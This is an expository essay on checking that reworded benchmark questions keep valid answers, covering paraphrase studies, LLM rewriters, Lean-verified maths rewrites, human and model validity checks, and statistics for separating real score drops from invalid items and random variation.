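Forbidding a model to abstain can show whether it still scores the right answer above the others, as it did for RoBERTa. But the test is fair only if every reworded question still has an answer. If a question no longer has one, any answer the model gives is wrong, yet scoring against the original answer key would count the old answer as correct.

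## Is it safer to rewrite the whole question?

Rewriting the whole question avoids some faults of single-word swaps. A paraphrase can turn the idiom "take the place of" into "replace" and fix the grammar around a new word. Paraphrasing with human checks has worked much better on SQuAD than swapping synonyms. But a paraphrase can also alter several of a question's conditions at once or add information. When a language model does the rewriting, the new question is sometimes easier than the original.

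### Gan and Ng's paraphrases

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, trained a neural network to paraphrase questions. It takes a question and a suggested word or phrase, and writes a new question that should include the suggestion. They trained it on about 490,000 pairs of similar questions from two question-and-answer websites, WikiAnswers and Quora, and then built a test set from SQuAD 1.1:

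1. They took every sequence of one to six words in a question, leaving out single words that are stop words.
2. They looked up each sequence in PPDB, an automatically compiled database of millions of paraphrases, and kept the matches that PPDB scored above 0.25 for equivalence.
3. They gave the network the question with each match as a suggestion, and it wrote a new question.
4. They discarded the new question unless a separate model scored its similarity to the original above 0.95.
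5. They picked 3,000 of the remaining paraphrases at random and had two crowdworkers rate each one for meaning and fluency.

Since the stop-word filter applies only to single words, the method can change whole phrases that contain stop words, which a word-by-word method can't.

One original question reads "the european court of justice cannot uphold measures that are incompatible with what?" Changing "incompatible" to "inconsistent" is harmless. Another paraphrase changes "cannot uphold" to "has not been able to uphold", which alters the meaning slightly because the question could now be about the court's record rather than its powers. The gold answer is probably still valid.

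The raters judged 78.1% of the paraphrases equivalent in meaning and 78.6% fluent. More than a fifth therefore failed on meaning despite passing a very strict similarity filter, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that such filters miss small changes. Gan and Ng kept a paraphrase only if both raters accepted its meaning, and then kept only one per original question, which left 1,062 paraphrases. The raters compared the two questions, and Gan and Ng don't mention showing them the passage, so the raters were checking the wording more than the answer.

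BERT's F1 was 90.78 on the original versions of these questions and 87.63 on the paraphrases. By exact match, it got 888 originals and 848 paraphrases right, a net loss of 40. Some failures were clearly model errors. In one question about a law of thermodynamics "associated with" heat exchange, the paraphrase used "related to" instead, and BERT's answer changed from "Second law of thermodynamics" to "nonconservative forces", which isn't a law. But 40 questions are less than 4% of the set, so a few invalid paraphrases that both raters missed could account for much of the drop.

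The drop is also far smaller than the 66 points Lin and colleagues reported for ELECTRA on QADS. Gan and Ng scored the same questions before and after rewording, and their raters judged each new question as a whole instead of one synonym at a time.

### Borrowing words from near a wrong answer

Gan and Ng also wrote 56 harder questions by hand. They looked for passages that contain a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, such as a second date, and reworded the question using words that appear near the wrong answer. A model that mostly matches words should then pick the wrong one. These are the F1 scores on both sets for BERT and two older reading systems, DrQA and BiDAF:

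| | 1,062 questions, original | Paraphrased | 56 questions, original | Reworded by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

One of the 56 is about the television series *Doctor Who*. According to the passage, 826 instalments "have been televised since 1963", and the makers began filming for HDTV (high-definition television) with a special in 2009. The original question is "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", and the gold answer is 2009. The new question is "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" It uses "since" and "televised" from the sentence about 1963, and the model's answer changed from 2009 to 1963.

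Both questions ask when high-definition broadcasts began, but "since" in the new one also implies that they have continued. If the series had gone back to standard definition in 2012, the original question would still have an answer, but the new one would presuppose something false. That didn't happen, so 2009 is still correct, and a reader could answer 1963 only by ignoring "in HDTV". The item is therefore valid, but Gan and Ng report no ratings for the hand-written set, and a writer trying to work in particular words may change the meaning more in other questions.

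With only 56 questions, each one is worth 1.8 points. BERT got 46 of the originals and 32 of the reworded versions exactly right, a net loss of 14 that is unlikely to be chance. BERT got 10 originals wrong, so at most 10 questions can have changed from wrong to right. If all 10 did, 24 changed from right to wrong. If rewording had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would happen only about 2% of the time.

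The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% margin of error on BERT's 25-point fall in exact match is between 11 and 19 points, depending on how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. DrQA got 22 of the reworded questions right and BiDAF got 17, a difference too small to rank them.

The 56 questions also aren't a random sample of SQuAD, because each passage needed a plausible wrong answer with words near it that the rewrite could use. They are good evidence that these models relied on matching words, as Jia and Liang had found, but they can't show how often ordinary rewording would cause such mistakes.

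Gan and Ng then retrained BERT with 25,000 extra questions, which a program had paraphrased using words that appear near wrong answers. The retrained model answered 39 of the 56 questions correctly, recovering half of its loss, and its F1 on the full SQuAD development set fell by only half a point. At least part of the weakness therefore came from the training data.

### When a language model does the rewriting

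Large language models can rewrite questions on a huge scale. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They report no manual check. Part of their evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning is that models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases grew. But adding paraphrases can never reduce the number of distinct answers, whether or not they keep the meaning. Their prompt also told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is risky for a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?"

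Language models tend to use standard, natural wording, which can make a rewritten question easier. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) measured a similar effect on answer options. Taking the best paraphrase of each option raised the probability models gave to both right and wrong options. For a small model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the wrong options gained slightly more and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points on a Spanish version of the harder ARC-Challenge, where the right options gained slightly more. The change in accuracy depended on which options were more awkwardly worded to begin with.

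Rewriting a whole question can also make it easier or harder. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Qwen3 4B averaged 2.9 points higher across all versions of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, than on the originals, while Qwen3 32B averaged 3.9 points lower. Small average changes, like those that Romanou and colleagues found for paraphrases in *Brittlebench*, can therefore hide failures on some questions that are offset by gains on others.

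Added detail can have a much larger effect. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), which builds a set of deliberately vague questions about tables, had to forbid the rewriting model from using certain column names so that it wouldn't make the questions precise.

In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) deliberately made vague questions precise. The title question doesn't specify which championship, which year or what counts as rich. The gold answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. They had one model rewrite such questions and another answer the rewritten versions. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 37.0 to 57.3.

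The rewriter saw the gold answer and was told to make the question fit it, which can hide a faulty item. Another question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". These are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner, but the only accepted answer is Mendelssohn. A rewriter can make that answer correct by dropping "Here Comes The Bride", but that changes the question.

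Huang and colleagues checked for leaked answers by measuring the word overlap between each question and its gold answer. The average overlap stayed at about 0.1 or less, although on Natural Questions it roughly doubled for one of the two models. This check misses clues that don't repeat words from the answer, such as "Abu Dhabi-owned" in "Which Abu Dhabi-owned club is the richest?", where the answer is "Manchester City". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for training questions that combines a comparison of wording with a model judge, which has a better chance of catching such clues.

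### Clarifying Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, rewrote an expert-validated subset of its biology and chemistry questions. They wanted to know whether a system that looks up documents for a user could use them to clarify the user's question, even if the documents don't contain the answer. They were not testing whether models can handle rewording.

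First, a model removed the answer from each question's background text. A second model then used the question, the correct answer and the edited text to write a clearer question. The models under test answered the new question without seeing the text. With gpt-oss-20b as the rewriter, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2%. The average gain across all the models and benchmarks in the study was 13 points.

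Majurski and Matuszek told the rewriter never to include the answer or anything that would reveal it. The rewriter also had to answer its own question, and a model judge, gpt-oss-120b, compared the new question and answer with the originals to catch changes of topic. The judge then rated from 1 to 10 how much each version of the question gave away its answer, and Majurski and Matuszek discarded any rewrite that scored higher than its original. They always scored the tested models against the original gold answer.

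They write that this filter makes the new benchmark "strictly more difficult". That is hard to believe, because GPT-5 mini's score more than doubled. The rating measures whether the question contains the information needed to answer it, but a question can contain none of that information and still narrow down the possible answers.

Rewriting a whole question can remove an ambiguity but also give a hint, as in one example from SQuAD 2.0. The original asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals, and the rewrite asks which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers generally operate in. The rewrite rules out "solid-state lasers", which would be a reasonable answer to the original. But it also leaves only a few likely answers, such as infrared and ultraviolet, so a model with no information about zinc sulfide has a fair chance of guessing correctly.

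Two of their other results suggest that added information explains much of the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, models did not consistently score higher on the rewritten questions than on the original questions preceded by the edited background text. When Majurski and Matuszek asked models to rewrite a question and answer it in one step, the gain disappeared. They think doing both tasks at once is too demanding. A simpler explanation is that the separate rewriter had seen the correct answer, while the models under test presumably had not.

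Some low scores on this benchmark come from errors in the answer key, which rewording the questions can't fix. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts repair the benchmark's questions and answer keys. On the items where the experts changed either one, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Most of the faults they found in the keys were wrong answers, so much of this rise probably came from crediting correct answers that had been marked wrong.

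To test only the effect of wording, a builder should hide the gold answer from the rewriter and tell it to add no facts. Without the gold answer, the rewriter may reword an ambiguous question to fit the wrong reading, so it is better to leave ambiguous questions out of the test.

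## How can a builder check that the old answer still holds?

For every reworded question, a person or program has to check that the gold answer is still correct. The weakest checks only compare the new wording with the old. Filters based on word and sentence vectors miss so many bad substitutes that they are useful at most as a first pass. Stronger checks involve answering the new question and comparing the result with the gold answer. For some mathematical problems, a computer can prove the correct answer.

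### Asking people to compare two wordings

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that many studies ask people the wrong question when they ask how similar an altered text is to the original. A rater could fairly call two sentences highly similar if they differ by only one word, even if that word reverses the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, an attack changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a sentence about a film and left the rest of the sentence alone.

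Morris and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful attacks per dataset and method. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack, another synonym method, averaged 2.70, so both failed. They don't report ratings of the same pairs under the "similar" wording, so it is unknown how much the wording affects the ratings. On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most popular option, so one or two raters per item are not enough.

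They then used such ratings to set stricter filters for TextFooler. On short film reviews, the average rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18 and the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Much of the model's apparent weakness may have come from edits that readers wouldn't accept. But Chiang and Lee found that this stricter version mostly swaps a word for another form of itself. Morris and colleagues show it changing "film" to "films", which raters have little reason to reject in a review. Even that kind of edit can matter in a question, because changing "Which rivers cross the county?" to "Which river crosses the county?" changes the expected answer from a list to a single river.

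Raters who compare only the two questions, as Gan and Ng's apparently did, also miss problems that depend on the passage. For example, "Who paid for the bridge?" and "Who financed the bridge?" look equivalent, but if the town council in the passage paid with a bank loan, the second question has two reasonable answers.

### Entailment models

An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A builder can turn the new question and the gold answer into a statement, as Jia and Liang did to write their distracting sentences, and use the model to test whether the statement follows from the passage. "Jonas Pell repaired the wooden lighthouse" follows from the earlier lighthouse passage. If a substitution changes "repaired" to "damaged", the statement no longer follows, and the builder can drop the item. Unlike a comparison of the old and new questions,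 this check takes the passage into account.

This check can show that the gold answer is correct, but not that it is the only correct answer. In the Ellwick passage, Ida Brandt designed the bridge and the town council paid for it. If "Who designed the bridge?" becomes "Who was responsible for the bridge?", the statement "Ida Brandt was responsible for the bridge" might well pass the check, although the council is an equally good answer.

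Entailment models also have the weaknesses that perturbed questions are meant to expose. When Morris and colleagues ran the original TextFooler on BERT models trained for entailment, it changed the models' predictions about 95% of the time. Many of those edits must have changed the correct label too. With the stricter filters, the attack still succeeded on 7.2% of examples from one entailment dataset and 14.8% from another. The opposite fault is also common. The open models that Thatikonda and colleagues tested often made the same prediction about whether a conclusion followed, even after an edit had changed the correct label. An entailment model can therefore reject a good item because of a harmless synonym, or accept a bad one because most of its words still match the original.

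### A language model as judge

A simpler method is to ask a large language model whether the two wordings mean the same. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a tool from IBM that applies any of 68 edits to a text, from extra spaces to full paraphrases, and uses a model to check whether they preserve meaning. Llama 3.3 70B judged 313 pairs of original and edited texts, three times each. It gave these shares the verdict "same meaning":

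| Kind of edit | Judged the same |
|---|---|
| Layout, such as line breaks and tabs | 1.00 |
| Equivalent conventions, such as date formats | 1.00 |
| Extra quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at either end | 1.00 |
| Changes to words, such as typos, synonyms and dropped stop words | 0.74 |
| All edits meant to preserve meaning | 0.67 |
| Edits meant to change the content | 0.15 |

The gap between 0.67 and 0.15 shows that the judge can distinguish the two groups. But it still accepted 15% of the edits in the last row, which included crude ones such as adding hidden instructions to the text. Changing one date or verb is subtler and probably harder to detect. The judge must also have rejected some valid edits, because it gave low scores to edits that disguise letters, such as writing 3 for "e", which a person can still read.

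Tran took all 313 pairs from only six source texts and didn't compare the judge's verdicts with people's. A rate of 0.74 for word changes could mean that about a quarter of them altered the meaning, or that the judge was too strict. The 99.8% preservation rate reported for *Brittlebench* also depends on who judged the items and what they were asked to judge.

The judge probably should have rejected one of the sample edits. A model had to restructure "What is the capital of France" while keeping the task and the answer the same. The table of examples cuts the result off after "Why did the capital of France", and the judge's verdict was "same". The missing words could still make that verdict correct, but it is hard to think of an ending that would make "Paris" the answer. Tran chose this example as a typical approved pair from its family, with a middling amount of change.

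Tran also measures how many characters each edit changes, so that the judge can't score well by approving nearly identical texts. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with the France question, where the judge approved the edit even though the wording changed a lot.

A judge is more useful for finding suspicious items than for certifying good ones. This one led Tran to two defects in the tool. In question answering, a builder can also give the judge the passage and the gold answer, and ask whether that answer is correct for the new question and whether any other answer would be too. This checks the answer's validity more directly than asking whether the two questions mean the same thing.

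### Agreement with a strong solver

A builder can also have a strong model answer both the original and the new question and check whether its answers match. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* uses this check on grade-school maths problems in 11 languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased the problems, and software confirmed that each paraphrase contained exactly the same numbers as the original. Gemini then solved both versions, and its answers matched for 87% to 100% of the problems, depending on the language and problem set.

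This check is partly circular, because the same model wrote the paraphrase and solved it. Suppose a problem says that Ann has 6 pens and Bo has "three times more", and the answer key gives 6 + 18 = 24. Gemini might interpret this as "three times as many", use that wording in the paraphrase, and answer 18 both times. The paraphrase has changed the correct answer from 24 to 18, but it passes the check because the researchers compared Gemini's two answers with each other and not with the key. Gemini's answers to the originals agreed with the key 86% to 100% of the time, so such cases can't be very common here, though they could be on harder questions.

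Gemini might also have memorized the answers, because the problems come from a public benchmark. A second test in the study reduces this concern. When the researchers changed one number in each problem, Gemini repeated its original answer only 4% to 16% of the time. If it had been reciting memorized answers, it should have repeated them far more often, since the wording was nearly identical. The researchers attribute the repeats to edits that happened to leave the answer unchanged. Some could instead be recall, and the only way to tell is to work out the correct answers to the edited problems.

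Circularity does more damage when a builder uses agreement to decide which items to keep. If a solver's answer changes after rewording, either the rewording broke the question or the solver is oversensitive to wording, which is the fault the test is supposed to measure. Suppose that 5 of 100 reworded questions are broken, and that the solver changes its answer on those 5 and on 6 valid ones. If the builder drops all 11, the solver will look perfectly robust on the remaining 89. Related models will probably look more robust than they are, too.

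A builder can use a solver that neither wrote the questions nor will take the test, and have people read the items where its answer changes. For easy items, the solver's agreement with the old answer is then good evidence that the answer still holds.

### People answering the new question

The most direct way to check a reading-comprehension item is to give people the passage and the new question without showing them the old answer, then see whether their answers match it. Two studies ran an equivalent check for sentiment classification, where the task is to say whether a review is positive or negative.

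In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Every altered review had fooled a model. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews, and never saw both versions of the same review. Participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the unaltered reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones.

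Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that people put 28.14% of the altered texts in the wrong class, but people also did this with 11.22% of the originals. To estimate how many edits really changed the sentiment, suppose that they reversed it in a share *s* of the texts, left it alone in the rest, and didn't make readers any less careful. Then

(1 − *s*) × 0.8878 + *s* × 0.1122 = 0.7186,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.22. If the edits instead made those texts so unclear that readers had to guess, 0.5 replaces 0.1122 and *s* rises to about 0.44. The real share of invalid texts is probably somewhere between the two. Without the unaltered reviews, there would be no way to make this estimate.

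The results differed greatly between attacks. People gave the expected label to 55.4% of the texts from BAE and another attack, CLARE, which is barely better than guessing. They did so for 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, not significantly below the rate for the original texts. Yet Chiang and Lee found that few of TextFooler's word swaps were true synonyms, and Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants rated its texts only 2.47 out of 4 for keeping the original meaning.

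The likely explanation is that a review with several wrong words can still be clearly negative, because the other words carry the same message. A question has far less repetition, so one wrong word can change who or what it is about. The same attacks would therefore probably invalidate a larger share of questions than of reviews.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to swap words in 170 film reviews so that a RoBERTa model would misjudge the sentiment, while preserving the meaning and grammar. The crowdworkers could see the model's prediction after each attempt. Other people then judged the sentiment of the edited reviews. By their judgment, only 58% of the reviews that fooled the model kept their original sentiment, compared with 90% of those that did not fool it.

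The same workers followed the same instructions in both cases, so the difference shows how strongly a search for failures selects invalid items. Four automatic attacks on the same reviews did better, keeping the sentiment in 82% to 93% of their successes. A builder who uses model-guided search should therefore check the items that the search kept, because a sample of everything it tried would greatly overstate how many of the kept items are valid.

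Having people answer the perturbed questions afresh works best if they can also reply that a question has no answer or more than one. This can also expose answer keys that were wrong from the start, which comparing the two wordings can't do. But it can't show that a perturbed question means the same as the original, so a builder who also needs that has to ask about it separately.

The check also needs people who can answer the question. They are easy to find for questions about a Wikipedia paragraph but very expensive to hire for a benchmark such as Humanity's Last Exam.

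### Proving a new answer

Instead of checking whether the old answer survives, a builder can work out a new one. *Break, Perturb, Build* does this for reading comprehension by splitting a question into reasoning steps, changing the steps, and generating a new question together with its answer. For mathematics, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, keep a rewritten problem only if a computer has verified a proof of its answer. They use Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a program can check line by line. RePro has five steps:

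1. Qwen3-Max, a large language model, rewrites a problem. It can change the numbers, the conditions or the story, but has to keep the type of answer and the method of solution. It is told not to solve the new problem.
2. The same model screens the result and rejects problems that are ambiguous, contradictory or unrealistic.
3. A second model translates the problem into a Lean statement that includes a proposed answer. Lean has to accept the code, and Qwen3-Max has to say three times out of three that it matches the English.
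4. A third model gets up to three attempts to write a proof, and Lean checks each one.
5. A language model copies the answer from the verified proof, without calculating anything, and a final check confirms that this is the quantity the problem asks for.

In one original problem, James pays $5 for 2 notebooks with 50 pages each, and the task is to find the cost per page in cents. In the new version, a student pays $16 for 4 sketchbooks with 80 sheets each, and the task is to find the cost per sheet in cents. The Lean statement is in effect (16 × 100) / (4 × 80) = 5. If the translating model had proposed 4, the statement would have been false and no proof of it could have passed. The answer happens to be 5 in both versions, but it usually changes. For example, the answer to another problem, finding where the function 3*x* − 8 equals its inverse, is 4, but it becomes 3 when the function is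 changed to 5*x* − 12.

The last step is necessary because a proof can be correct without answering the question. For example, a proof might establish that *x* = 3, *y* = 4 and *x* + *y* = 7. If the problem asks for the sum, only 7 is the correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues compared RePro with three earlier methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder problems that range up to olympiad level. The table gives the share of new problems with a correct answer, and the share of original problems for which each method produced a new one:

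| | GSM8K, correct | MATH, correct | GSM8K, produced | MATH, produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 87.1% | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ITD | 89.1% | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |
| VarBench | 95.1% | 87.4% | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| RePro | 100% | 100% | 88.3% | 59.2% |

ITD is the closest of these to an answer-preserving perturbation, because it rewords a problem while keeping its numerical relations. Nearly a fifth of its answers on MATH were still wrong.

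RePro's answers score 100% for correctness partly by definition, because Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if it has passed the pipeline, and RePro discards any that haven't. Their human audit is better evidence. Auditors examined 600 new problems from each method, with the answers but not the proofs, and found no faults in RePro's. If they were right about all 600, the true error rate is probably below about 0.5%. But they also agreed with the automatic verdicts on all 2,400 problems, which is surprising because people often disagree about whether a question is valid. Zhou and colleagues don't say who the auditors were or how many judged each problem.

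Choosing easier problems doesn't explain all of RePro's advantage. On the MATH problems that RePro managed to rewrite, the other methods were right only 87% to 89% of the time. The equivalent figures for GSM8K are inconsistent. Auto-Dataset's reported accuracy is 80.65% on the 88% of problems that RePro could rewrite, and 87.10% on all problems. Even if it had got every remaining problem right, its overall accuracy would have been at most 83%.

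Requiring a proof excludes many problems, especially hard ones. RePro kept 92.2% of the problems it tried at the easiest level of MATH and 33.7% at the hardest. The overall rate of 59% gives extra weight to the hard levels, because the researchers kept drawing problems until they had about 200 successes at each level. With equal numbers of attempts at each level, it would be about 67%. On 30 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, RePro produced nothing. The prover was a small model with 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one should do much better, but any prover will succeed more often on problems that are easy to state and prove in Lean.

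#### From English to Lean

Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the English problem. For example, the answer to "How many 40-seat buses do 130 people need?" is 4. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so "130 / 40 = 3" is a true statement with a very short proof. If the translation left out the need to round up, Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 3.

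RePro again relies on a language model to catch such errors, though the model's instructions do mention rounding. Asking it three times adds little, because Zhou and colleagues set its temperature to zero, which makes a model give almost the same reply every time. The same model also wrote and screened the problem, so a misreading at the start could survive the writing, screening and checking. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the translation has no formal guarantee.

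A proof also doesn't show that a problem makes sense. In one faulty problem from tests of VarBench, a week has 8 days and the solver must work out how many hours that is. Lean would still accept a proof that 8 × 24 = 192.

Recomputing the answer also changes what the test measures, because the numbers and sometimes the conditions are different. Zhou and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest level of MATH, while some other models gained. New problems with longer solutions tended to cause slightly larger drops, so difficulty may explain part of the change. RePro is therefore more useful for detecting memorised answers than for testing sensitivity to wording. To test sensitivity to wording, a builder could keep the numbers and conditions, change only the English, and require the proved answer to equal the gold answer.

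### A checking procedure

For questions about a passage, the evidence supports something like this:

1. Have people answer a sample of the original questions. This shows how often the key is wrong and how often careful readers miss a correct one.
2. Use software to confirm that the names and numbers in each new question are unchanged and that the passage still contains the gold answer.
3. Have a strong model answer each new question from the passage. It should be neither the model that wrote the questions nor one that will take the test. Mix in some deliberately broken questions to see how many it misses.
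4. Give people every item on which the model disagreed with the key, and a random sample of the others. They should answer from the passage without seeing the key or the original question, and be free to reply "no answer" or "more than one answer". If a search selected the items, sample from those it kept.
5. If the test is supposed to isolate wording, ask other people whether the old and new questions ask for the same thing. Don't ask whether they are similar.
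6. Correct or remove the invalid items, and publish the number checked and the number that failed. Even if all 100 items in a random sample are valid, up to about 3% of the rest could still be invalid.

For mathematics and logic puzzles, a program or a proof can replace the model in step 3, but people still need to check that the formal version matches the English.

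## How much of a fall in score is the model's fault?

Few builders have the resources to check every item, so they often know roughly how many items are invalid but not which ones. On invalid items, the original answer is now wrong but still marked correct. The score on the perturbed set therefore mixes these answers with correct answers to valid items, and simple algebra can separate the two contributions.

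### Correcting for invalid items

Let *a*₁ be the model's accuracy on the perturbed set, *v* the share of invalid items, and *g* the rate at which the model still gives the old answer on them. If *A* is its accuracy on the valid items, then *a*₁ = (1 − *v*)*A* + *vg*, and so

*A* = (*a*₁ − *vg*) / (1 − *v*).

Suppose a model scores 90% on the original questions and 75% on the perturbed ones, and 15% of the perturbed items are invalid. If the model never gives the old answer on those, *A* is 0.75 / 0.85, or 88.2%, and faulty items explain nearly all of the fall. If it gives the old answer on half of them, *A* is (0.75 − 0.075) / 0.85, or 79.4%, and most of the fall is real. Here is *A* for other values, with *a*₁ still at 75%:

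| Invalid items | *g* = 0 | *g* = 50% | *g* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.9% | 76.3% | 73.7% |
| 15% | 88.2% | 79.4% | 70.6% |
| 25% | 100% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

A model that got 90% of the original questions right is unlikely to get every reworded question right, so a result of 100% suggests that the estimate of *v* is too high or the estimate of *g* is too low. The last column describes a model that ignores the changed words. Invalid items raise its score, so its real fall is larger than the measured fall.

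The builder can estimate *g* by scoring the model against the old key on items that the checkers rejected. With only 30 such items, the margin of error is up to 18 points either way, so it is better to report *A* as a range than as a single figure. *g* should also be estimated separately for each model, because two models that both score 75% could differ by several points on the valid items.

The checkers make mistakes too, which affects *v*. *SALUS* (2026), a system for finding errors in benchmarks that turn questions into database queries, handles this with a standard correction:

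true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

If checkers flag 20% of items, catch 80% of the invalid ones and wrongly flag 10% of the valid ones, the true share of invalid items is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%. The catch rate and the false-flag rate have to come from a sample with more reliable labels. *SALUS* estimated them from 200 hand-labelled items per benchmark.

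The original accuracy must also be calculated on only the questions that remain valid after rewording. Suppose the test has 1,000 items, 150 of them become invalid, and *g* is 0. The model got 900 originals right and now gets 750 items right, all of them valid. If the 900 included all 150 items that became invalid, the model originally got 750 of the other 850 right, so its accuracy on valid items hasn't fallen. If the 900 included only 120 of the 150, its original accuracy on the other 850 was 91.8%, and the real fall is 3.5 points.

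### Flips and repairs

Comparing average scores can hide flips because repairs, where a wrong answer becomes right after rewording, cancel them out. The change in accuracy is the number of repairs minus the number of flips, divided by the number of questions. With 50 flips and 48 repairs among 500 questions, the score falls by only 0.4 points, although 98 results have changed. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words had almost no net effect on the score but changed about fifty of each model's answers.

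McNemar's test uses these counts to judge whether a fall could be chance. With *b* flips and *c* repairs, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, meaning that if flips and repairs were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 5% of the time. The formula leaves out questions with the same result both times because they give no evidence about whether flips or repairs are more likely.

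Take two invented models that each answer 180 of 200 original questions correctly and 170 of the reworded ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 166 | 155 |
| Flips | 14 | 25 |
| Repairs | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong both times | 16 | 5 |
| χ² | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Both models fall by 5 points, but only model A's fall is statistically significant. Model B's answers change more often, and in both directions, so its net loss of ten correct answers could more easily be due to chance. The lack of significance doesn't mean that model B is more robust, since it fails on 25 of the 180 questions it had originally answered correctly, while model A fails on only 14.

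When the counts are small, an exact calculation is better than the formula. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a case with eight changes in one direction and one in the other. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would be as likely as getting at most one head or at most one tail in nine coin tosses, which is 20/512, or about 4%.

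A builder who tests many models or many kinds of edit will also find some significant results by chance. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of how option order affects multiple-choice answers, ran 36 comparisons per benchmark and applied Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 36, the next with 0.05 / 35, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Model A's result would not be significant after this correction.

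Invalid items can also produce a significant result. If 6 of model A's 14 flips were on invalid items, 8 flips and 4 repairs would remain, and χ² would drop to 0.75. The builder has to check flips and repairs in the same way, because removing invalid items from the flips alone would leave them among the repairs and make every model look better than it is.

Agreement between models can show which flips to read first. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't include, and another has a garbled correct option. In a third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, although models can also share a mistake.

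### Asking the unchanged question again

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the question doesn't. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Anthropic's model Opus 5 twice on the same 18 flawed problems, all of which it should have rejected. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of them. If the second run had used reworded problems, those changes would have looked like the effect of rewording. On 20 flawed problems of another kind, which it nearly always failed to reject, only one verdict changed.

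If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* each time, the chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the next is *p*(1 − *p*). For 100 questions with *p* = 0.8, an average of 16 answers would change from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right without any edit to the questions. The effect is worse if the builder keeps only the questions that the model got right the first time, as some studies do. The model would get about 80 of the 100 right and then about 16 of those 80 wrong on a second run, so its score would fall from 100% to 80% with no change to the wording.

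The control for random variation is to ask the original question several times and compare the variation in the answers with the variation across rewordings. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) did this for models that rate a robot's progress on an instruction. The standard deviation of the ratings averaged 0.09 over ten repeats of the same instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases of it, so random variation explains little of the effect of paraphrasing.

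Repeated runs also make smaller effects detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging many answers per question removes only the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Comparing a model's answers to original and reworded questions should benefit at least as much, because one model's results on two versions of a question are probably more alike than two models' results on the same question.

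Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute, because a model with two almost tied answers will give the same one every time it sees the same question and still switch after a trivial edit.

#### A harmless edit as a second control

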